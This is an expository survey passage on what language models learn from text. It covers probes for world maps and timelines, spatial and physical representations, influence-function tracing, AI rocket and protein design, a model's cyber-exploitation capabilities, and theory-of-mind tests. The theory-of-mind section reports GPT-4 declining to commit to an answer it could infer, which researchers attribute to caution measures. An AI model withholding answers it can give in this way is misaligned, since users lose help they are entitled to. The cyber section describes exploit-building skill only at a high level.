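A probe trained to predict coordinates from a model's activations can produce a rough world map even if the model has no such map. If the activations contained only a separate signal for each country, the probe could learn to output the middle of France whenever the "in France" signal was on. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured the error of each prediction as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the true location than the prediction was, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to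 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error, which went from 0.115 to 0.119. The evidence for a timeline is therefore stronger than the evidence for a map, and Gurnee and Tegmark considered their geographical result only weak support.

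*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis without a language model, using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place name predicted the place's coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, and the same method predicted people's year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places and people with the same name, predicted year of death as well as the smallest Llama 2 model did. Where Llama 2 did better, it was mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method was poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century.

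This weakens the inference from a successful probe to a world model, because the robot vacuum cleaner test requires that no equally simple function can get the answer from the input, and averaged word vectors come close to getting it. Text could still teach geography, since word vectors also come from text alone and work because writers mention Lyon near other French things. The map seems to be coarse, and much of it is already present in which words appear near each other. *Probing the Limits of Mathematical World Models in LLMs*, by Kvinge, Coda and colleagues, found something similar for numbers, with representations that reproduced a patch of the plane but tended to be local and fragile.

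None of this shows that the model uses its map. Gurnee and Tegmark did test this for time, by fixing the activation of a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model while it completed a sentence about when someone wrote a song, a film or a book. Changing the fixed value could change the predicted decade for all three. This is direct evidence of use, but it comes from only one neuron and three prompts. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in widely used languages, the models whose activations laid out dates most neatly along a line were also the most accurate at tasks such as date arithmetic and converting time zones. This evidence is broader, but it is weaker than evidence from an intervention because better models might simply have both.

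### Objects in a described scene

A model can store the locations of cities during training, but it has to represent the arrangement in a sentence such as "The cup is above the table" when it reads the sentence. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a post-trained Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights, using sentences about 61 objects and six spatial relations. They asked whether the model's representations of these relations behave like directions in ordinary space, so that "left" is the opposite of "right", and "above" plus "right" gives the diagonal between them.

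When the activations were reduced to three dimensions, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sums for flat diagonals were off by an average of only 6 degrees. In the full activations, the same sums were off by 67 degrees. "Left" and "right" were still about 15 degrees from being exact opposites, but "in front" and "behind" were more than 80 degrees away, so their directions were almost unrelated. The three-dimensional space is therefore one component of a much less regular representation.

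To test whether the model uses this component, the team added one of the directions to its activations and asked where the object was:

| Direction added | Answers that matched it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The researchers suspect that "in front of" is hard to steer because it is spread over several tokens, but this doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word. The successes may also show less than they appear to, because the team checked only whether the answer contained the intended word. Adding a direction for "above" might make the model more likely to write "above" without changing how it represents the objects' positions. The Othello interventions faced a stricter test, because changing one disc had to change which moves were legal elsewhere on the board. A comparable test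 would move the cup and then ask about a book that the text had placed relative to it.

### The whole scene or only what the task needs

A model may not need to keep track of everything a text describes. Suppose a text lists the objects in three boxes, including a key. Someone who only has to say how many objects are in each box can remember three numbers and forget the rest, but then can't say what each box will contain if the key is moved. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) suggested in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* that earlier probing studies disagreed because some looked for facts the model needed for its task, while others looked for facts it could discard.

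They borrowed the idea of state abstraction from reinforcement learning. An abstraction $\phi$ treats some different situations as the same. The most detailed kind in their study keeps everything needed to predict what any action would do. A coarser kind keeps only how useful each action is for reaching the goal:

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s_1, a) = Q^*(s_2, a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

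where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best total reward available after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The coarsest kind keeps only the best next action. In many tasks these are hard to tell apart. The researchers point out that in Othello one can work out most of the board from the list of legal moves, so finding the board in Othello-GPT might show only that the network had kept what it needed.

In one planning task, a text describes a row of containers, the objects in each and a target arrangement, and the model has to plan a series of moves, grabs and drops to reach it. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights succeeded in 3% of cases without fine-tuning and 88% after fine-tuning on plans. Probes showed that models which did the task well tended to keep goal-related information, such as which object to pick up next and its direction, and to lose the rest of the scene. Models that performed close to chance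 kept neither kind of information well. Phi-3, which was fairly good at the task without fine-tuning, followed the same pattern as the fine-tuned models.

The probes read the model's activations only at the point where it was about to predict its next action. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens, so a fact missing at that point may still be available when a task requires it. Still, the study suggests that a model trained to plan well may not be able to answer other questions about the same scene.

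### Continuing a series of measurements

Models can also predict physical systems that the prompt never describes in words. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, gave Llama 2 nothing but a list of numbers from a simulated system and had it continue the list. One of the systems was the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection that behaves chaotically. Llama 2 reads numbers digit by digit, so the researchers could recover its full prediction for the next value by multiplying probabilities. They compared these predictions with the true rules of each system. The error fell roughly as a power of the number of values $n$ in the prompt:

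$$\text{error} \approx C\, n^{-\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as many values would halve the error. The model was not fine-tuned on such data, so it must have learned each system's behaviour from the prompt. This may have little to do with physics, because a good general method for continuing sequences would produce the same result. The experiments with letters from hidden Markov models showed that language models have such methods.

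*Uncovering Emergent Physics Representations Learned In-Context by Large Language Models* (2025) looked inside models doing this kind of task. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and found features that correlate with the system's energy, a quantity that is central to physics and does not appear in the list of numbers. But a feature can correlate with energy just by tracking how widely the numbers vary. For a weight swinging on a spring without friction, the energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}kA^2$, where $k$ is the stiffness of the spring and $A$ is the size of the swing, so if the spring stays the same, the energy depends only on the size of the swing. Only an intervention could show that the model treats energy as something the system conserves. A harder test is whether a model can recover laws that its training text does not contain, which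 researchers have tried with models trained on old books.

### Physical reasoning in late 2026

The leading chatbots now learn from images as well as text, so their success on a physical problem does not show what a model can learn from text alone. The matching experiments give a rough idea of how much captions add. Training on text alone produces an approximate match, and paired examples make it more precise. Even the pooled method of Yin and colleagues leaves an error of about 1%, while CLIP, which learned from captioned images, had an error of 0.06% in the earlier comparison.

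Language models no longer give senseless replies to practical requests, as GPT-2 did, but a subtler failure has lasted into 2026. Researchers assign a fruit to each point of a 4-by-4 grid and give a model a list of the fruits passed on a long random walk across it. The prompt then gives a few pairs of fruits that lie two steps apart in one direction, such as "lime" and "fig", and asks which fruit lies two steps from another fruit in the same direction. Lepori and colleagues found that both open and closed models failed at this, although the activations of the models that researchers could examine contained the grid's layout.

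Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, reduced the failure by putting complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk and a different arrangement of fruits, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. In Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion weights, a probe recovered the grid equally well with or without the examples, but the examples moved the model's map of the grid into a different set of directions in the activations. Erasing the map, compared with erasing random directions, also damaged the answers more when the examples were present. The models had built the map even without the examples, but had made little use of it. The same kind of prompt improved results in Othello, on web tasks and on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which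 the model must infer the rule behind a few coloured grids.

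## How does reading about engineering become the ability to do it?

A textbook can state that the line through the points (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 3. It can also explain how to find the slope of any line, by dividing the change in height by the change in horizontal distance. Someone who learns the method can answer every question of this kind, not just the one whose answer they remember. Engineering depends heavily on methods, so it matters whether a language model learns them from its training text or only memorizes answers.

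### Tracing answers back to documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this by working out which pretraining documents had most affected a model's answers. The direct way to measure a document's effect is to remove it from the training data, train the model again, and see how much the probability of the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so the team used influence functions, which estimate the change without any retraining:

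$$\text{influence}(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on document $x$, and $f$ is the log-probability of the answer. The symbol $\nabla$ lists how much a quantity changes when each weight rises slightly. The last term describes how document $x$ pushes on the weights during training. $H$ measures how quickly the loss on the whole training set rises as the weights move, so $H^{-1}$ converts the push into the shift that would result, given everything else the model has to predict. The first term converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A document with a score of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

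For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is far too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it. They checked the method on a smaller problem by removing the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set and retraining. Accuracy dropped more than when they removed the same number of examples at random.

They studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model had to do two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7 and find the slopes of lines, while the larger model had to find slopes and solve simple equations. For every question, the team ranked the same 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens), sampled from the whole course of pretraining.

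For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential documents included one that stated the answer. For the reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer only twice, and both times its steps were in separate documents. With the larger model, the figures were 30% for the factual questions and zero for the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with a step of the solution, but they ranked outside the top 500.

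The documents that mattered for reasoning often showed a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included documents that calculated a slope in code or with a formula. One of them was a short JavaScript function for the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that resembled the maths problems but needed no reasoning.

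The models had therefore learned methods they could apply to new numbers, but the methods were narrow. Documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. The 5 million documents were only a sample, and it could have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the tasks were so simple and the documents they found were so relevant. The answers came from fine-tuned versions of the models, but the researchers traced only pretraining, so they would have missed any effect of practice during fine-tuning. A model can also have a method without applying it reliably, as McCoy and colleagues found with GPT-4's temperature conversions.

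Code seemed to be especially important. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential about ten times as often as they would by chance, and other sources of code about twice as often. But code was also unusually common among the documents that most *reduced* the probability of the model's answers. The rankings therefore show that code affects reasoning, but not that more code would improve it. To test that, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in how much code they were trained on.

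### Designing rockets in a simulator

No single formula produces a rocket design. A larger motor sends the rocket higher, but it costs more and needs a wider body, which adds drag, so engineers usually test a design and revise it. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) examined whether language models could do this with RocketPy, a flight simulator whose predicted peak altitudes have been within 2% of real rockets' altitudes. The model chose a motor from a list and set the size, shape and material of the body, nose, fins and parachutes. RocketPy then simulated the flight.

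In the easier task, the rocket had to reach 3,048 metres, or 10,000 feet. The score was

$$R = 0.5A + 0.15C + 0.15V + 0.1S + 0.1D$$

where $A$ is accuracy of altitude, $C$ is cheapness, $V$ is a gentle landing, $S$ is whether the rocket stayed in one piece and $D$ is how little it drifted. Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the scores below are out of 100. A rocket that missed the altitude by 10% lost 5 points, and one that cost $400 lost 6. In the harder task, the rocket had to come down at a point more than 5 kilometres from the launch site, and accuracy of landing made up most of the score.

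Simonds tested several leading models of the time without training them on the task, and compared them with a person with several years' experience in university rocketry competitions. Simonds also trained Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion weights, with reinforcement learning on scores from the simulator.

| Designer | Altitude: start | Altitude: best | Landing: start | Landing: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
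| Claude 3.7 | 62.1 | 75.7 | 28.5 | about 69 |
| o1 | 60.6 | about 69 | 31.2 | 71.8 |
| Human | 44.3 | 76.6 | 46 | 91.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 with RL | 19 | 80.0 | 2 | 95.6 |

The starting score is the average of ten separate attempts for Claude 3.7 and o1, the first attempt for the human, and the average at the beginning of training for Qwen.

Claude 3.7 and o1 began the altitude task well ahead of the human, so they had usable knowledge of rocketry. Pretraining is the obvious source, since manuals and physics textbooks are common on the web, but both models' post-training may also have included physics problems. The prompt helped too, because it contained the motors' specifications, an example of a valid design and the code that calculated the score.

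The models were worse than the human at improving their designs. The human reached 76.6 on the fifth attempt, while Claude 3.7 levelled off just below that in a run of 30. Simonds argues that the models learned something from the simulator's feedback, because revising one design produced better results than taking the best of ten independent ones (74.8 against 69.7 for Claude 3.7 on the altitude task). But the revision scores came from the best of three runs, which gave the models about three times as many chances, so some of the difference may be luck.

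Reinforcement learning changed the results much more. Qwen started far behind every other designer and finished ahead of them all, landing its best rocket 12 metres from the target. Because Qwen had thousands of attempts and the human had ten, its average scores are a fairer guide than its best ones. By the end of training, an average Qwen design scored about 76 on altitude and 94 on landing, roughly equalling the human's best altitude score and beating the human's best landing score.

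Simonds ran the later training and recorded the score from beginning to end, so its contribution is unusually easy to see. The contribution of pretraining is harder to measure. Qwen needed some relevant ability at the start, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt scores zero. Simonds believes that knowledge of physics and engineering explains why about 3,000 simulated flights were enough, and estimates that older forms of reinforcement learning would have needed many times more. The study did not compare Qwen with these methods or with an ordinary optimisation program that adjusts the same dimensions by trial and error, so it is unclear how much Qwen's reading about rockets contributed beyond the ability to write a valid design.

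The scores also don't show how general the skill was, because they come from tasks Qwen had practised. Qwen may have learned how to design rockets, or it may have found one very good rocket for each task. Testing it on a new target altitude in a different wind would help show which.

### Designing proteins with reasoning and code

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can attach to. Researchers who want a protein that attaches to a particular target, perhaps to block it, often use neural networks built for this purpose, such as RFdiffusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose language models designing such proteins using reasoning and code.

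The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) describes how a model worked on one target, part of an immune-system receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how a designed protein might interact with the target, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. This resembles what Ruis and colleagues found on a much smaller scale, where models applied general methods to cases that no document had solved.

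In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The protein company Onava tested 322 designs in a laboratory, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, but the two figures come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable.

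Of the 35 successes, 18 were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026), a Japanese report. The 10.9% success rate is for the whole process, including the specialised models. To isolate GPT-6.2's contribution, one could give the same specialised models cruder shapes and see how far the rate falls.

A second experiment tested whether the language model could also write sequences. The model redesigned the loops that six nanobodies, a small kind of antibody, use to grip their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. These success rates, 70% and 66%, are much higher than the earlier 10.9%, but redesigning part of a protein that already binds is easier than inventing one.

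OpenAI also ran tests on computers, where the best results mostly came from an internal research model. MotifBench tests whether a model can design a protein around a given structural feature. The internal model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. In another test, GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how small molecules fit into proteins 93% of the time, compared with 50% for DiffDock-L, a specialised program. OpenAI warns that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks. The test of how known molecules fit known proteins seems especially exposed to this, because published papers and databases may contain the answers.

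*Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang, December 2026) gives a reason to take the warning seriously. Ouyang asked Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 to work out how proteins fold, checked its reasoning for signs of memorisation, and concluded that it relied on recall. Recall can help with folding because the structure of a natural protein may be in the training data. It cannot by itself produce a new binding protein, whose structure cannot be in that data, though a model might get most of the way by adapting a published one.

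The claim that GPT-6 designs proteins without specialised models is about the tools it uses while generating a design, not what it learned from. It could have learned the chemistry from articles and textbooks, and methods for handling 3D shapes from public code. But its training data may also have included many protein sequences and structures, and it may have practised designing proteins in post-training. Ouyang writes that recent frontier models seem to have trained on large amounts of biological data. OpenAI has worked with such data before. Its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, an earlier specialised model that learned from proteins together with information about their evolution and function. Outsiders cannot tell how much protein data went into GPT-6, so they cannot say whether its skill came from reading about proteins or from training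 on proteins themselves.

### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a large increase in its capabilities, gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work. The model's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #2*, calls it a "step-change" in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found it better than earlier models and reported that it could do tasks that take human professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models had struggled with beginners' exercises.

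Anthropic presents these skills as a by-product of general gains in coding and reasoning. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) suspects that they came mainly from reinforcement learning aimed directly at cybersecurity. Millidge has no inside information and calls the argument highly speculative, but readers can check several of its points against public evidence.

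The first is that the subject suits reinforcement learning well. A program can check whether an attempt succeeded far more easily than a model can produce a successful one, and models can practise on plenty of public software. Anthropic had already built the necessary infrastructure for training models to write code. Millidge also points out that the improvement was very large in cybersecurity, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. He thinks a larger round of pretraining improves many abilities moderately, while a sharp rise in one ability usually means that developers have trained for it. Companies had produced similar jumps in mathematics and coding competitions that way.

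Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working exploit. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding new weaknesses was less clear. Among 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the defensive programme, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models had already been very good at finding weaknesses.

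Both explanations can account for this imbalance. Building an exploit is a long programming task in which the model can test each version, so general progress in coding should help. It is also the easiest part of the work to score automatically, so direct training should help too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that Mythos will do best on popular open-source software and worse on industrial control systems and medical devices, because models perform best on material like their training data. That pattern would also fit both explanations, since the relevant training data could be the code the model read in pretraining or the code it practised on later.

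According to Epoch AI's report, outsiders tested two versions of Mythos Preview. One was an early internal checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through development, and it was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The version partners received in April was much stronger. Both had probably finished pretraining, since even the early version could carry out such tasks. If so, much of the improvement came from later training. Epoch AI does not say what that training contained, and general coding practice could have produced the improvement as easily as cybersecurity practice.

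The two accounts therefore overlap. "General gains in coding" can come from reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so Anthropic's explanation does not imply that the skills came from predicting text. Millidge considers existing coding skills essential, because without them a model would almost never succeed at a cyber task and would have almost no successes to learn from. They disagree about whether Anthropic also trained the model on cybersecurity itself, and only the company's training records could show that.

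Millidge predicts that if the training tasks matter more than the size of the model, developers who build similar tasks will be able to bring existing open models to a similar level, probably by April 2027. Their success would show that targeted training is enough to produce such skills, but not that Anthropic had used it.

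## What do models learn about people by predicting what people write?

What someone writes depends on what they believe, want and know. A man who finds his parking space empty will text a friend that his car has been stolen, unless he remembers lending it to his sister. A model predicts his message better if it keeps track of what he knows, even when nobody has written it down. Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind. *Making sense of transformer success* describes it as essential for interpreting sentences with verbs such as "think", "believe" and "desire", and therefore for writing new ones.

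However, a model might predict the text nearly as well by using a simpler rule. In most stories, people look for things where they left them, and a model could learn that pattern without representing anyone's beliefs.

### The cat in the basket

Psychologists test children with false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something that the child knows is false. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave such tasks to language models. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. When John comes home, he will look in the basket because he doesn't know the cat was moved. GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a 98% probability as the place John would look. Kosinski argued in 2023 that either models now had a theory of mind or the standard tests did not measure one.

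Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the stories. In each version below, the right answer is the box:

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|
| The containers are a glass chest and a transparent box | Chest (94%) |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | Basket (97%) |
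| The question is what Mark thinks, and Mark moved the cat | Basket (99%) |

Ullman suggested that the training data might have contained so many stories of this kind that the model had learned to predict that people would look in the wrong place. He also argued that such failures should outweigh the successes. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it has memorised answers, not that it is 99% good at multiplying.

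Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, used 40 new tasks. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them, so that models could not have memorised them. Each task included stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get every version right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. The true-belief stories rule out the simplest shortcut, which is always naming the old location, but not subtler ones. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for tests of associative learning like those used with animals.

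*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT models with 757 people on the altered stories, which earlier work in the dispute had not done. It confirmed that the models did badly, but the people also failed half of the changes. Since people have a theory of mind, failing these stories is weaker evidence that a model lacks one than Ullman had assumed. Some of the changes also test physical knowledge, such as what someone can see through glass, so a wrong answer does not necessarily come from a mistake about beliefs.

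Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could fail a question even when it could make the inference required. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and Jill has only just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear. But when asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it always answered correctly that she didn't. The researchers suspected that measures to make the chatbot cautious had kept it from committing to an answer to the first question.

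### Base models and harder tests

GPT-4 and most of the other models in this dispute had been through post-training. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, provide better evidence about prediction alone, because many of their 41 open models were base models. They used 192 short passages in which someone moves an object, with its owner either present or absent, and which end with a phrase such as "John thinks the book is in the". The models did not have to answer a question. The team compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

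$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{old location}) - \log p(\text{new location})$$

This number should be positive if John was away and negative if he saw the move. By this standard, the best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model scored 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. One of the best was a base model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, while post-training made no significant difference. Predicting text can therefore produce some sensitivity to what a character knows, though only 14 of the 41 models clearly showed it.

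Both people and models chose the old location more often when the last phrase was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false, so a model can learn this association from text. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the range for the models. Whether John had seen the book being moved affected people much more than any model, although the models had read far more text than any person could.

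Leading chatbots do better. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 did better than adults on the most deeply nested questions, which stack six mental states the way "I think that you believe that she knows" stacks three. In one part of *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that requires models to state characters' beliefs, GPT-5 scored between 73 and 91 on seven kinds of story, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights scored between 59 and 83.

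Models still have some of the old weak points. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, because models might have read the originals. Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions when it reasoned before answering, and 7 points out of 10 on the same questions when it didn't. On the other four it scored zero either way, and the other models did little better. Those four questions were about stories with transparent containers or with objects placed on things instead of in them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although anyone entering the room would see the flower. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they could not picture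 the scene. Claude's remark also fits Ullman's explanation that a familiar plot triggers a familiar answer. The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

A model can also answer such questions correctly without answering them as people do. People who know where an object is tend to overestimate how likely others are to look there, a bias called the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 showed none of this bias in a test published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), giving a probability of about 100% to the place where the character would expect the object. A model that simply predicted what people would say ought to have shown some of the bias.

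### Tracking beliefs inside a model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, 2025) looked inside models to find how they correctly answer questions about what characters believe. They worked mainly with the post-trained version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes a container holds. The correct answer is "coffee" for her own container and "unknown" for Bob's.

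The team proposed that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. At the word for each drink, the model stores the labels of the matching character and container. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model uses their labels to find the label "second drink". In a later step, it uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers ran the model on a second story in which Carla came first and used tea, then copied activations from that run into the run on the original story. The model should then answer "tea" if the copied activations contained the word itself, and "beer" if they contained only the label "first drink", because beer was the first drink in the original story. "Beer" is not the correct answer for either story, so a model that gives it must be using the label. The model answered "beer" when the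 activations copied at the last token came from layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they came from after layer 56. This is strong evidence that the model retrieves the label first and the word later.

Other stories stated whether one character could see the other. When the character could not, the model answered "unknown". Copying in the activations for the sentence about visibility from a story where the character could see changed the answer to the name of the drink. The model was therefore using the information about who saw what.

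This looks like a general procedure rather than a memorised plot. But much of it links names to facts and is not specific to minds, so it would work equally well for stories about which drawer holds which tool. The team also studied only stories that the model had answered correctly, and these stories stated who could see whom. With Ullman's glass chest, the model has to infer what someone can see, so it could have this procedure and still give the wrong answer.

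### Forecasting social experiments

Knowing where John will look requires only a little knowledge of people. Forecasting how a population will react to a message requires more. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. In such an experiment, some people might read an argument for a policy before saying whether they support it, while others answer without reading it. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of people with varied backgrounds in each condition, then calculated

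$$\text{predicted effect} = \text{mean answer with the message} - \text{mean answer without it}$$

The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as forecasts by people.

GPT-4's training data could have included descriptions of some of these experiments. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It found that correlations remained high for studies whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so remembered results cannot be the main explanation. Several open models also predicted well.

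What the models had learned is less clear. GPT-4 had been through post-training, but the arguments, complaints and opinion polls on the web are a likely source of the ability. The web also contains a lot of social science, including accounts of which kinds of message tend to work. A model could use these to forecast an experiment's results without representing how any individual would respond.

Predictions can also correlate highly with the true effects and still be far off. If the true effects of three messages are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4's predicted effects were also about double the real ones on average, according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who reviewed the *Nature* study. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still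 comparable to those of experts.

Effects that depend on circumstances are even harder for models to predict. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when a message persuades younger people but not older ones. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes another study, in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of field experiments but did worse on those about gender and those outside Western countries.

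### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, to predict individual choices. They trained it on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The training loss counted only the tokens for those choices. The team tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants left out of the training data.

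Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each type of experiment. With natural logarithms, those losses mean that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, while the psychologists' models assigned 57%. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama did in experiments unlike those Centaur had trained on, including some on logical reasoning.

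Centaur is weaker evidence about pretraining than the forecasts of survey experiments, because it was fine-tuned on the same kind of data it had to predict. Llama without fine-tuning is more relevant, and its loss was 0.58, almost as good as that of the specialised models. Even this result doesn't reflect pretraining alone, since the prompt includes the participant's earlier choices and the model can pick up their habits from those.

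*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) helps to separate the contributions of fine-tuning and the base model. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen base models on the same data. On familiar experiments, size hardly mattered, and a model with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur. On eighteen new experiments, the larger models were clearly better, and only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best base model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mostly taught the models about the kinds of experiment in their training data, while their ability to predict behaviour in new experiments depended much more on the base model.

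Critics have asked whether Centaur uses the content of the experiments at all. Earlier studies, each covering four experiments, had found that it kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the participant's past choices. Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models on a wider range of experiments. When they replaced what participants saw and the feedback participants received with generic placeholders, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had gained from training and did worse than chance. Past choices alone cannot explain how well these smaller models predict.

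Another objection is that predicting each choice from a person's real history is easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested this by feeding Centaur its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task the better option switches partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. In a card-sorting task with changing rules, it stuck to old rules much more than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike results when they ran Centaur this way on three other kinds of task, but the critique found problems on one of those too.

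*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. Oh and Gobet largely accept this about such models. They think the models are useful for showing how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can tell how much a theory has yet to explain.

### Simulated people and real ones

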